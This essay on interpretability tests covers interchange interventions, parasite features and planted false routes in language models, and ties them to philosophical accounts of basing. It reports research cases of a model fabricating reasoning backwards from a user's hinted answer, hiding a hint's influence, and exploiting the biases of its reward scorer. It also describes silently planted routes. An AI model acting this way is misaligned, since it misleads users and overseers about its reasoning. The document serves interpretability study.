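Suppose each state has a steering value and a gender value, which is between −1.1 and −0.9 for men and between 0.9 and 1.1 for women. The verb is plural when the steering value is above 1 and singular when it is below −1. For ordinary sentences with one subject, the steering value is between −3 and −2. The map adds three times the difference in gender value to the steering value.

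- If the source is about a woman and the base about a man, the difference is at least 1.8. The steering value rises by at least 5.4, from −3 or more to at least 2.4, and the verb becomes plural.
- If both are about men or both about women, the difference is at most 0.2. The steering value changes by at most 0.6, and the verb stays singular.

The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives general conditions under which an invertible linear map can do this. A steering direction and a discriminative direction must exist, they must not be the same direction, and the feature must separate the inputs cleanly enough. Let *t* be the steering threshold (1 in the example) and *m* the largest natural steering value, ignoring its sign (3). Let *g* be the smallest gap between a natural value and the threshold (1). Let *d* be the distance from 0 beyond which all gender values lie (0.9), and *s* the largest difference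 within one gender (0.2). The last condition is

*g* / *s* > (*m* + *t*) / (2*d*).

In the example, any multiplier between 2.2 and 5 will work. The conditions do not require the two directions to be related in the network's own computation.

As with the earlier theorem on non-linear maps, the proof works only for algorithms that fit the network's ordinary answers. The network in the example does not meet this requirement, since it gives women a singular verb. The new theorem also covers only suitable pairs of directions, but it needs no curved maps. A second version, for rotations, requires *d* to exceed *m* + *t*, because a rotation can't amplify the difference it reads. It also requires the states to vary little within each group. In the example, *d* is only 0.9 and *m* + *t* is 4, so the theorem does not guarantee a parasite for rotations.

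Sutter and colleagues tested the gender example on Pythia-1B, using a rule that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, so they measured how far each swap moved the odds between singular and plural verbs. Their map, a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates, had strong effects in many layers, stronger than those of a rotation alone. In GPT-2 medium, however, a rotation did just as well, and either kind of map changed the odds about twelvefold in its best layer. The usual form of DAS, which uses a rotation, can therefore have the same problem.

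This rule is an implausible account of how a model chooses verbs, and whole-state patching should show that it is wrong, since copying the whole state from a sentence about one woman should still give a singular verb. The second task is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might first compute whether to carry a 1 into the tens. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so moving "no carry" from the second sum to the first should give 81. The benchmark *MIB* had proposed this variable, but researchers could not find it with rotations. With the slightly freer map, Sutter and colleagues found a subspace in layer 20 that steered the answer as predicted.

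They then removed the two-dimensional subspace from the network's state and ran the additions as usual. Accuracy was 98.8%, against 99.1% without the removal. The network therefore hardly needed the subspace, even though changing it was enough to steer the answer. If the network had relied on it for the carry, many sums that need a carry should have come out wrong. Removing random subspaces of the same size gave 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so the small drop may be real. Other components could also have compensated for the loss, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

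A further control makes compensation a less likely explanation. The same kind of map was trained to use the carry to change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, and every version succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. Nobody thinks Llama adds 7 when the ones digits need a carry, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that the subspace holds the carry the model uses. The model may still compute a carry elsewhere or encode it non-linearly.

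Whole-state patching is no help with the carry, because it would produce 29, the source's own answer, and not 81.

Sutter and colleagues regard the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found as a special case of parasite features, in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant. In other parasite features, both directions may be active in ordinary runs. The swapped state can then closely resemble a state the network reaches on other inputs, so measuring its distance from natural states may not detect the parasite.

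### Planting false routes

In a real network, nobody knows which successful swaps are false, so it is hard to say whether a method for detecting them works. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, get around this by adding false routes to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit computes

*a* = max(0, *u* · *x* − *b*),

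where *x* is the input to a later layer and *u* is a chosen direction. The threshold *b* is slightly higher than *u* · *x* gets on any prompt in the experiment. The unit therefore stays silent on all of them, and the model's decisions don't change. It can fire only when an intervention pushes the state further than usual.

They planted four kinds of route:

- In the silent kind, new units act directly on the choice between the two answers.
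- In the hijacked kind, the new units drive one existing neuron.
- In the distributed kind, they drive 64 existing neurons.
- In the in-range kind, they drive 128 existing neurons, each of which stays within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual.

The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". In 928 set-ups, Liu and Chen carried out about 1.4 million interventions and recomputed each answer with the planted routes switched off. They counted a successful intervention as a false success if it no longer produced the intended answer.

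Measuring how far the swapped state lies from natural ones fails to detect such cases. On the "he" or "she" task it is worse than guessing, because the false successes lay closer to natural states than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted route can alter the decision after a small, ordinary-looking change, while the model's own route often needs a larger one. A large distance may also be harmless, as when it lies in directions that later layers ignore.

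Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines what happens after the swap:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Carry out the swap and note the answer and its margin over the alternative.
3. Repeat the swap, but force every later neuron into the range recorded for that answer.
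4. Divide the lost margin by the margin of a typical ordinary answer.

In the small network with answers A and B, unit 3 naturally takes only the value 0. Forcing it back to 0 removes the first altered state's answer A. The second altered state keeps its answer because unit 1 is within its natural range.

The table shows the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen false success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. Each range covers the averages for the models and tasks. The first column of results combines the silent, hijacked and distributed routes.

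| Detector | Routes with unusual neurons | In-range routes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Forcing neurons into their ranges | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Projecting onto similar natural states first, then forcing | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

The high scores in the first column are unsurprising, since the detector checks for the same kind of activity that Liu and Chen planted. In-range routes are a better test, and detecting them remains an unsolved problem. If every neuron already has a normal value, forcing each into its normal range changes little. Replacing the later activity with the closest match among similar natural states helps in several cases, but no method was reliably better than chance on the "he" or "she" task in Qwen. Individual results are also unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one set-up on different hardware,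 the number of false successes fell from 246 to 66.

Trained swaps often used the planted routes. On the "he" or "she" task, when DAS trained on models with silent, hijacked or distributed routes, those routes supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of successful swaps. On the verb task, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, but reached 76% in Qwen. DAS used in-range routes less, in 6% to 38% of successful swaps in most set-ups. The DAS loss does not depend on which route produces the answer, so training will tend to find a false route when that route is easier to use.

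Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the main directions that carry the real signal. On the "he" or "she" task, when the routes involved unusual neurons, DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through those routes. A tester might take these successes as evidence of a second, independent representation.

In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on planted routes from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the real signal was barred, at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on the planted routes. The penalty can redirect the search to a real cause if one is available, but does not prevent it from finding a false one otherwise.

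### How common false passes are

Liu and Chen ran the same detector on the four models without planted routes. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range for more than a typical answer's margin. Even when they barred DAS from using the strongest direction in the larger Pythia model, none of its 2,232 successes relied on such neurons that much. Those successes probably used parts of the real signal that the restriction had missed.

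Qwen was the exception. With one or four of the strongest directions barred, about 30% of its successes on the verb task and 12% to 14% of those on the "he" or "she" task depended on out-of-range activity. All of these cases were at the last position in the text. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without a planted route, they can't confirm which mechanism produced the answer.

The low figures for standard interventions are evidence against only one kind of false route, the kind that involves unusual neurons. On models with planted routes, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the false successes of this kind, but at most 2.6% of those with in-range routes. The detector also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss a route through attention or another word.

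Other evidence suggests that false directions are easy to find. Makelov and colleagues found one in a block with random weights, and Sutter and colleagues found parasites in several models using only a few constructed tasks. Both sets of results can hold, since a network may contain many directions that would give a false pass, while a search where there is a strong real signal usually finds that signal first. The risk therefore seems highest when the tester searches a component with little influence of its own, excludes the obvious signal, or tries a freer map after a rotation has failed. Nobody has measured how many published alignments are parasites or depend on in-range combinations.

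### Checks to run after a successful swap

The first check takes only one extra swap per pair, while the later ones need more runs or more training. Each check can fail in its own way, so a tester should not stop at the first good result.

1. **Copy the whole component that contains the learned part.** If this has no effect and the learned part has a large one, suspect a false pass. The check does not apply when the predicted answer belongs to neither the base nor the source, as with the carry, and it can miss a false direction if the component also contains the real route.
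2. **Remove the part of the direction that the next weights ignore, and swap again.** A large fall in the effect suggests a disconnected direction. The check can reject a faithful direction, as Wu and colleagues showed, and it can miss a parasite whose discriminative direction has some other use in the network.
3. **Repeat the swap with later neurons forced into their natural ranges.** If the answer disappears, the swap probably depended on activity that ordinary runs don't have, though later layers may also have reacted to the forcing. The check misses most in-range routes. It may also miss parasites, because a steering direction that is active in ordinary runs need not push any neuron out of range. Planting a known route first shows what the check can detect in the model at hand.
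4. **Remove the learned subspace from ordinary runs.** If the network answers as well as before, it probably does not need the subspace, and random subspaces of the same size show how much damage to expect by chance. A backup elsewhere in the network can hide the loss of a real cause. A fall in accuracy is not proof of a real cause either, since the subspace may overlap with something else that the network needs.
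5. **Train the same kind of map to produce effects that nobody believes in.** If the carry can change the sum by 7 as easily as by 10, success with 10 means little. This control shows that the map is too free, but not that the proposed variable is absent. If the nonsense effects fail, the tester may simply have chosen ones for which no steering direction exists.
6. **Repeat the successful swaps in different contexts.** A swap that leaves the network in an unusual state may fail when the surrounding text changes. No tester can try every context, and a false route that works everywhere will pass.

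The lab-report network could pass all six, because it does answer from the state *Z* and its fault is in the route it normally uses.

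## Recognising a deviant route in the network's own computation

A swap can succeed through a route that the network never uses by itself, like those that Liu and Chen planted. Even if a tester has ruled this out and the swapped state does produce the answer in ordinary runs, the evidence may reach the answer in the wrong way. How this shows up in swaps depends on where the fault is. For example, something irrelevant may set the state, or the network may apply the wrong rule to the right evidence.

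### The detour in the lab report

The lab-report network passes every test that swaps its state *Z* between ordinary reports. If a tester suspects that the word "urgent" influences the answer, they can swap *Z* once with the word in the source report and once with it in the base report. The two results show that the word acts through *Z* and not around it.

For a third swap, the tester searches the state for a part that carries only *S*, the combined result of the two tests. If there is one, moving it from an urgent report with two negatives to an ordinary report with two positives changes the answer to "not infected". In that case the network combines the tests correctly, but the word "urgent" overrides the result at a later step. The lab-report network has no such part, because *Z* is a single number that already mixes the test results with the word.

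A tester who doesn't suspect the word can look for reports where *Z* and *S* differ. Once swaps have located *Z*, this takes only ordinary runs. If one report in 1,000 contains "urgent", and three quarters of those have a negative result, a random sample of about 4,000 reports has a 95% chance of including at least one where they differ. The tester still has to work out what is unusual about that report, and the method finds nothing if no report in the collection contains the word.

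Something similar may happen when language models handle syllogisms. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the mechanism behind arguments of the form "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". They found one that does not depend on what the terms mean, but other attention heads, which carry knowledge of the world, seem to interfere with it. Whether a conclusion is true has no bearing on whether it follows, so these heads would have the same role as "urgent". A tester could check this by copying their activations from an argument with a believable conclusion into one of the same form with an absurd conclusion.

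### A verdict that the network computes but does not use

A network can also work out the right verdict but base its answer on something else. Suppose each lab report ends with a doctor's guess, and the network repeats the guess. It may still compute *S*, and a probe could read *S* from its activations. But swapping *S* doesn't change the answer, while swapping the state that holds the guess does. The good model therefore fails at the first swap for which it predicts a change. This failure doesn't show what determines the answer.

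Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found that a network stored a value in some places where it seemed to have no effect on the answer. They trained a small language model to take three numbers, compute *s* = *x*1 × *x*2 + 1, and answer with *s* × *x*3 + 1, taking the remainder after division by 50 each time. Before answering, the model runs six silent steps that produce activations but no words. A probe could read *s* at all six. Liang and Pan then changed *x*2 in the input and restored the original activations at one position at a time. This recovered the right answer in up to 100% of cases at the position just before the silent steps, about 80% at the first step, about 70% at the second and none at the later ones.

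The later copies may still be usable. In another experiment, Liang and Pan let the answer draw on only one of these positions at a time, and any one of the first four steps was enough to recover most of the accuracy. Restoring the third or fourth step alone probably had no effect because the first two still supplied the wrong value. A state that has no effect when swapped alone may therefore be a backup, which the tester can check only by blocking the other copies as well.

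A network can also represent a hint that did not determine its answer, so finding the hint inside the network does not show that the answer depended on it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert had chosen A. They called a response motivated if the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, resistant if the model kept its own answer, and aligned if it chose the hinted option both times. They excluded responses whose written reasoning mentioned the hint. In Qwen and Gemma, a probe still identified the hinted option from the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning, with over 86% accuracy. It did well even when the model had not followed the hint.

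Other probes predicted motivated responses before the model had written anything. Given one motivated response and one other, they ranked the motivated one higher 65% to 82% of the time. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features behind these predictions cause the behaviour. A swap could test this by moving the features from a run with a hint for A into a run with a hint for B. If the answer changes from B to A, the features carry the hint's influence.

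### Steps worked out backwards from a hint

An intermediate step can affect the answer and still be based on the wrong information. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. Claude can't compute that cosine directly. The prompt also said that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

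Lindsey and colleagues traced this with an attribution graph, a map of which internal features raise or lower which others on a particular prompt. The 0.8 came from the 4 in the hint and the upcoming multiplication by 5, so Claude had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the hinted answer, Claude's written steps consistently led to the new one. When they tried the square root of 0.64, which Claude can compute, it always found that the square root of 64 is 8, regardless of the hint.

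Swapping the cosine itself would not expose the backward route. The table compares the two ways of reasoning, assuming that Claude then multiplies whatever cosine it has written by 5.

| What the tester changes | Forward reasoning | Backward reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The written cosine, from 0.8 to 0.6 | The answer becomes 3 | The answer becomes 3 |
| The angle, with the same hint | The cosine changes | The cosine stays at 0.8 |
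| The hint, from 4 to 3, with the same angle | The cosine stays the same | The cosine becomes 0.6 |

The step from the cosine to the answer is sound in both cases, so a high-level model that begins with the cosine passes the test in both. To detect the fault, the tester has to include the angle and the hint as variables and change them separately. The evidence from Claude covers only a few prompts. The graphs also could not show why Claude attended to the hint, because the method does not trace what directs a model's attention.

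### The right premises and the wrong rule

Suppose the two test results agree in every report the tester has. A network that requires both to be positive then gives the same answers as one that requires only one. Swapping a single premise separates the two networks, but swapping the verdict doesn't. If the tester moves *R*1 alone from a report with two negatives to one with two positives, the swap creates a combination of results that none of the reports contains. The right rule, which requires both positives, then gives "not infected", and the wrong rule gives "infected".

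Studies of small logic problems show how much the choice of swaps matters. In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave language models rules such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", stated which variables were true, and asked for the value of C with a short proof. In Gemma-2-9B, they found four families of attention heads. One family finds the relevant rule, one moves that information to where the model will answer, one processes the facts, and one picks the first word of the proof.

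Hong and colleagues let only 13 of these heads work normally and froze all the others at their activations from a prompt that asked about the other rule. The model kept 94% of its preference for the right first word. When they also froze any one of the four families of heads, that figure fell to 17% or less, and for three of the families the preference reversed. They then made a prompt with the two rules in the opposite order, which doesn't change the answer, and swapped in the part of its activations that the rule-finding heads use to locate a rule. This pushed the model towards the answer for the wrong rule, as expected if those heads find the rule.

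These tests could miss a wrong rule at the last step. Hong and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B only on "or" problems. When one of the two facts is true and the other false, a model can start the proof correctly by naming the true one, without reading "or". They tested Gemma-2-27B on both "or" and "and" problems, which let them swap the two words. The swap revealed heads that read the word and strongly affect the answer, so the evidence that a model uses the logical rule is stronger for Gemma-2-27B than for the two smaller models.

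*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 kinds of logical rule in four models. Replacing activations with averages did the most damage in early layers for the facts, in middle layers for the logical expression and in late layers for the question. This order held even when the prompt gave the expression before the facts, which suggests that it does not just follow the layout of the text.

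Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts in which changing a fact reversed the answer and the model got both versions right. This filter can hide a wrong rule. Suppose C is true if A is false or B is false, but a model ignores A and answers that C is true exactly when B is false. When A is true, the model is right for both values of B, so the filter keeps that pair. The model is wrong only when A is false and B is true, and the filter removes any pair that contains that case. The filter kept 75% of pairs for Qwen3-8B but only 35% for Mistral-7B, and independent guessing would keep 25%. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their claims to successful reasoning.

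### Two routes that are each enough

Suppose the lab-report network computes *S* correctly in two places and answers "infected" if either copy is 1. If the base has two positives and the source two negatives, replacing one copy doesn't change the answer, because the other copy is still 1. Replacing both changes the answer to "not infected". If the base has two negatives and the source two positives, replacing either copy changes the answer. In a conceptual paper on such cases, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) recommended switching components off where they are active and on where they are not, and intervening on several components at once.

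A network can hold two copies of a sound verdict without harm, but the same redundancy can hide the effect of a hint. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's aligned responses, the model chooses the hinted option with or without the hint. The hint may have played no part, or it may have fixed the answer, with the model's own reasoning taking over only when the hint was absent. Removing the hint can't distinguish these cases because the answer stays the same in both. A tester can instead leave the hint in place and replace the state that carries the model's own answer with one from another question. If the model still chooses the hinted option, the hint is enough by itself to produce that answer.

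Older experiments seemed to show that language models have many backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer and found that another increased its effect to compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same for individual attention heads on ordinary text, although the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

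Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a different explanation. A component that seems to step in after a removal may have been opposing the removed signal all along. Imagine a backup that starts to work only when the main signal is gone, and a counterweight that always pushes against the signal in proportion to its strength:

| Strength of the main signal | Contribution of a backup | Contribution of a counterweight |
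|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 0 | −1 |
| ½ | 0 | −½ |
| 0 (removed) | 1 | 0 |

Each contribution rises by 1 when the signal disappears, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by removing the signal, but can by halving it.

Ahmad and colleagues applied this idea to four language models that had to judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal strength, λ = 1, to the value it takes on the opposite statement, λ = −1, which is a full swap. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line,

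*E*(λ) = *a* + γλ,

where *a* is what the direction contributes independently of the signal and γ is how strongly it responds. For 52 of the 68, γ was negative, which makes them counterweights. The other 16 pass the signal on. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

Ahmad and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, the task on which researchers first reported backup heads. Seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. Compensation is therefore weak evidence that an answer had a second sufficient route. Real backups may still exist elsewhere, since they chose the 81 directions for their links to words for truth and falsity.

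In real models, routes often combine to produce an answer, rather than each being sufficient alone. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned in training to exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers, one of which favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". A strong route led directly from general recipe features to the answer, and a weaker one passed through features for the scorer's biases. Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so the strong route was not enough on its own to produce "Chocolate". However, the researchers set the bias features to negative values, which may do more than remove their contribution.

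### Errors that cancel

Two mistakes can also cancel on every ordinary input. Take the network that adds *X* and *Y* and then adds *Z*. Suppose its first step gives a sum that is 1 too high whenever *Y* is even, and its second step subtracts 1 whenever *Z* is even. If *Y* and *Z* are always both even or both odd in the tester's examples, every answer is right.

Let the base be 1 + 3 + 5 and the source 2 + 4 + 6. If the tester swaps the source's first sum into the base, the good model predicts 6 + 5 = 11. But the network's first step gives 7 on the source, and its second step makes no correction because 5 is odd, so the network answers 12. If half of the examples have even values of *Y* and *Z*, half of all random swaps fail in this way. The tester doesn't have to suspect the two errors beforehand, because the swaps separate them.

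A constant error is harmless if a later step cancels it. When the first step always adds an extra 1 and the second always subtracts it, every swap succeeds, as it should, because the network is storing each sum as a number 1 higher.

Cancellation can also make a cause look irrelevant. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The boulder makes the hiker duck and ducking saves the hiker's life, yet the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a word in a prompt might raise the score for an answer through one state and lower it by the same amount through another. Removing the word would leave the score unchanged, but swapping only one of the two states would reveal the word's influence. When either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, however, both states must be swapped to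 reveal their influence.

### Unexpected algorithms and odd mechanisms

A route can be surprising without being deviant. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. This is surprising because Llama represents the months on a circle, so one might expect it to move six places around the circle.

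Using DAS, the researchers found the starting month and the number of months to add just before the MLP block in layer 18, with an IIA above 95%. After that block, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the IIA for the answer reached 100%. These results show where Llama combines its inputs. To find out how, the researchers swapped states between tasks. When they moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. Moving the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem made Llama answer 14 or sometimes 114. Swaps of this second kind gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March but produced different numbers after the swap, so the state holds more than the month.

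The same swaps showed where some wrong answers came from. Twenty months after October is June, because 20 + 10 = 30 and subtracting 24 for the two full years leaves 6. When Llama got such questions wrong, moving its state into an addition problem still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

This algorithm is not deviant, even though nobody expected it. The sum comes from the month and the number in the question, it is relevant to the answer, and subtracting multiples of 12 is a sound way to turn it into a month. The route would need a fault to be deviant. For example, the sum might also include an unrelated number from the prompt, such as a year. Llama might compute the sum but take its answer from a hint instead. Or it might always subtract exactly 12, which is wrong in general but gives the right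 month for every sum from 13 to 24.

A route that skips a step is not necessarily deviant either. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, examined questions that could be solved in two steps and that Llama 3 3B answered correctly. The model usually found the English opposite of a word before giving the Spanish for it, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, it showed almost no detectable trace of the director. About 82% of all examples clearly belonged to one type or the other. A remembered link between a film and a year can be good enough for ordinary questions, but it would become a fault if the prompt supplied a different director and the model still gave the remembered year.

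Llama's addition is also odd at the level of individual neurons. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP block in layer 18, in clusters that each track the sum's position on a cycle of fixed length. For example, 14 and 24 share a position on a cycle of length 10 but not on one of length 20. The researchers found cycles of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama's representation of sums. All of these lengths divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a position on every cycle, which fits the stray answers of 114.

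Swapping the whole sum can't reveal any of this, because the high-level model treats the addition as one step. McCain would ignore such a mechanism, as he ignores Sally's strange neural pathway. That seems right for questions about months, because the sums never come near 100. If a question did produce a sum of 114, a network that relied only on these cycles could process it as 14 and answer "February" when the right answer is "June". To find out whether an odd mechanism matters, a tester therefore has to add its parts to the high-level model and look for inputs on which the mechanism fails.

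### Which forms a tester has to think of first

Swaps can only recombine what the tester's inputs contain, so a tester can usually find an unsuspected fault only if those inputs happen to include whatever the fault depends on.

| Form of deviance | Pattern in the first swaps | What exposes it | Must the tester think of it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour through a mixed state | Swaps between ordinary inputs succeed | A source in which something irrelevant sets the state | Yes, unless such inputs turn up in a random sample |
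| Idle verdict | Swapping the verdict changes nothing | Swapping whatever does fix the answer | Not to notice the failure, but usually to find its cause |
| Step worked out backwards | Swapping the step succeeds | Changing the evidence and the hint separately | Yes, unless the tester varies every part of the prompt |
| Wrong rule | Swapping the verdict succeeds | Swapping one premise at a time | No, if the tester can try every combination of premises |
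| Two sufficient routes | Removing either one changes nothing | Changing both together | Only that there may be a second route |
| Errors that cancel | Swaps between similar inputs succeed | Swaps between inputs with different errors | No, if the pairs are random and varied enough |
| Odd mechanism below the variables | Every swap succeeds | A model with finer variables | Yes |

Even in the cases marked "no" in the table, the search can still be too large. A computer can easily try all 1,024 combinations of ten true-or-false premises, but the facts in an ordinary document have far too many combinations to try. Finding a second route among 1,000 components could require intervening on 499,500 pairs for a single input, and more if three components can substitute for one another. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time, though it can miss components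 that matter only together.

In the cases marked "yes" in the table, computing power cannot replace the right idea. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had a clear guess about what they would find when they examined the cosine problem, and that their experiments do not simulate an audit in which nobody has such a guess.

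## What a passed test shows under each account of basing

Suppose that another lab-report network passes every test. Using a rotation, a tester finds *R*1, *R*2 and their combined result *S* inside it. Swaps give the answers that the good model predicts, with or without the word "urgent", and none of the checks suggests a false pass. The network then reads a report with two positive results and answers "infected". The argument that it bases this answer on the test results has five premises:

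1. In the high-level model, the evidence supports the answer and each step is a good inference.
2. The network matched this model on the swaps that the tester tried.
3. A network that matched on those swaps would also match on untried swaps between reports of the same kind.
4. A network that matches the model in this way reaches its answer on this report by the model's steps.
5. If supporting evidence produces an answer by good steps, the network bases the answer on that evidence.

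The tester's records establish premise 2. Premise 3 is an inference from a sample. If 3,000 randomly drawn swaps all succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 swaps drawn the same way would fail. For reports of a new kind, the evidence is less direct. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate causal variables in language models. Those variables helped to predict whether a model would perform well on a variant of its task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

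Premise 4 applies a general pattern to one answer. A network that usually works from *S* might have memorised the answer to this report. The tester can check by using the report as the base and setting *R*1 to the value it has for a report with a negative first result. If the answer changes to "not infected", a memorised answer did not determine the output.

Whether premise 5 is true depends on what basing is.

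### Direct causes in a network with layers

*The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* (McCain 2011) requires each reason to be an actual cause of the belief. The swap that checks for a memorised answer also tests this, because it shows that the first result made a difference on this report. If the network has a backup, the tester can switch it off first, as McCain's definition allows.

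Directness is harder to establish. In the good model, *R*1 affects the answer only through *S*. If the tester holds *S* at 1 and swaps *R*1, the answer stays "infected", so *R*1 is not a direct cause. Stronger evidence that the network works through *S* is therefore also stronger evidence that the results act indirectly. Counting layers as variables makes this worse, because every activation affects the answer through the layers after it. Only the last state before the output would then be a direct cause.

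McCain can exclude the layers from the set of variables. He follows Woodward in letting the purpose of an inquiry determine the variables, which may mix levels, as when a biologist considers both molecules and populations. For basing, McCain thinks the set should mainly contain mental states that can justify or undermine a belief, though he allows that it may also include neurological damage. An activation in the fifth layer is not in itself a reason to think that someone is infected. But *S* stands for "both tests are positive", which is a reason, so by McCain's rule it belongs in the set. The network then bases its answer on *S*, and *S* on the results, but it does not base its answer on the results.

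Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of McCain's later book, explains directness in two ways and treats them as equivalent. Under the first, evidence causes a belief directly if it does not detour through "evidentially irrelevant mental states". Under the second, it does so if it does not act through any other mental state. The two conditions give different results here because *S* is relevant to whether the patient is infected, so *R*1 is a direct cause under the first but not the second.

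McCain's formal definition uses the strict condition, but the looser one suits networks better. The looser condition allows the results to act through *S* and still excludes the thought about butterflies. It would also answer Flowerree's objection that evidence is never a direct cause, because a juror's impression that the man is guilty is relevant to whether he is guilty. However, directness would no longer be purely causal. Swaps can't show which intermediate states are relevant, so someone has to judge that separately.

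McCain's last condition is that the reasons would sustain the belief without its other direct causes. Swapping the results doesn't test this, but scrubbing the rest of the report does. If the answer stays "infected" however the tester scrubs the rest, the results are enough to sustain it within that range of reports.

But scrubbing can miss an influence that is always present. If every report carries the hospital's letterhead, the tester only replaces that letterhead with an identical one. McCain's condition would require removing the letterhead.

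A network that passes both kinds of test therefore comes close to meeting McCain's conditions, if we either leave *S* out of the variables or adopt the looser idea of directness. Swaps across many reports also show how the network treats other cases, which his conditions leave out. Flowerree raised this gap when she objected that Chet's bias appears only when we ask how he would judge other applicants. She suggests that a reliabilist, who holds that a belief is well based if a reliable mechanism produces it, could avoid her objection about directness. Passing many varied tests is good evidence of a reliable mechanism, as long as the high-level model itself usually gives the right answer.

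### Evidence of a habit

On Turri's account, the results are the network's reasons if their causing the answer manifests a habit of reasoning. We learn about habits by observing behaviour in many situations, so many swaps provide the right sort of evidence. Swaps of *S* show how the network uses the combined result, but we also need ordinary runs on reports with different results to show whether the network computes *S* from those results.

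Having a habit doesn't guarantee that a particular answer manifests it. The demon who shatters a fragile vase as it lands attacks only fragile things, so if a tester replaced the vase with a sturdy one, the sturdy one would survive, as expected. The tester would have to intervene on the demon's ray to find out what broke the fragile vase. Similarly, swapping *S* can't show whether the state produces the answer through the network's usual route or sets off some odd process that happens to give the same output. The tester has to examine the steps in between, and Turri doesn't define manifestation in a way that would determine which steps are acceptable.

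Blake-Turner describes a more demanding disposition, that of treating a consideration as a reason for a belief. Someone who has it will tend to cite the consideration when asked why they hold the belief, and to give up the belief on learning that the consideration is false or does not support it. Suppose a report has two positive results and a note that the laboratory contaminated both samples. A network that computes only *S* would still answer "infected". It is stably disposed to move from positive results to that answer, but it lacks part of the disposition to treat them as reasons.

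The original tests miss this because the high-level model has no variable for contamination. A tester can add a variable *C*, which is 1 when a note casts doubt on the samples, and require the network to answer "infected" only when *S* is 1 and *C* is 0. Moving *C* from a report with such a note to one without it should change "infected" to "not infected", or to "unclear" if that answer is allowed. No list of doubts is complete, but a network that responds to many kinds of doubt has more of the disposition than one that responds to none.

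Blake-Turner also raises the possibility of a dispositional theory without a causal requirement. Under such a theory, the swaps would still be evidence of the disposition, but the causal link they reveal would not be part of what basing is.

### Could a network take the results to support its answer?

Ye's account requires the results to cause the answer because the thinker takes them to support it. In a trained network, the rule that connects results with answers is usually built into the weights. Interchange interventions change activations but not weights, so there may be no variable for this rule that they could swap.

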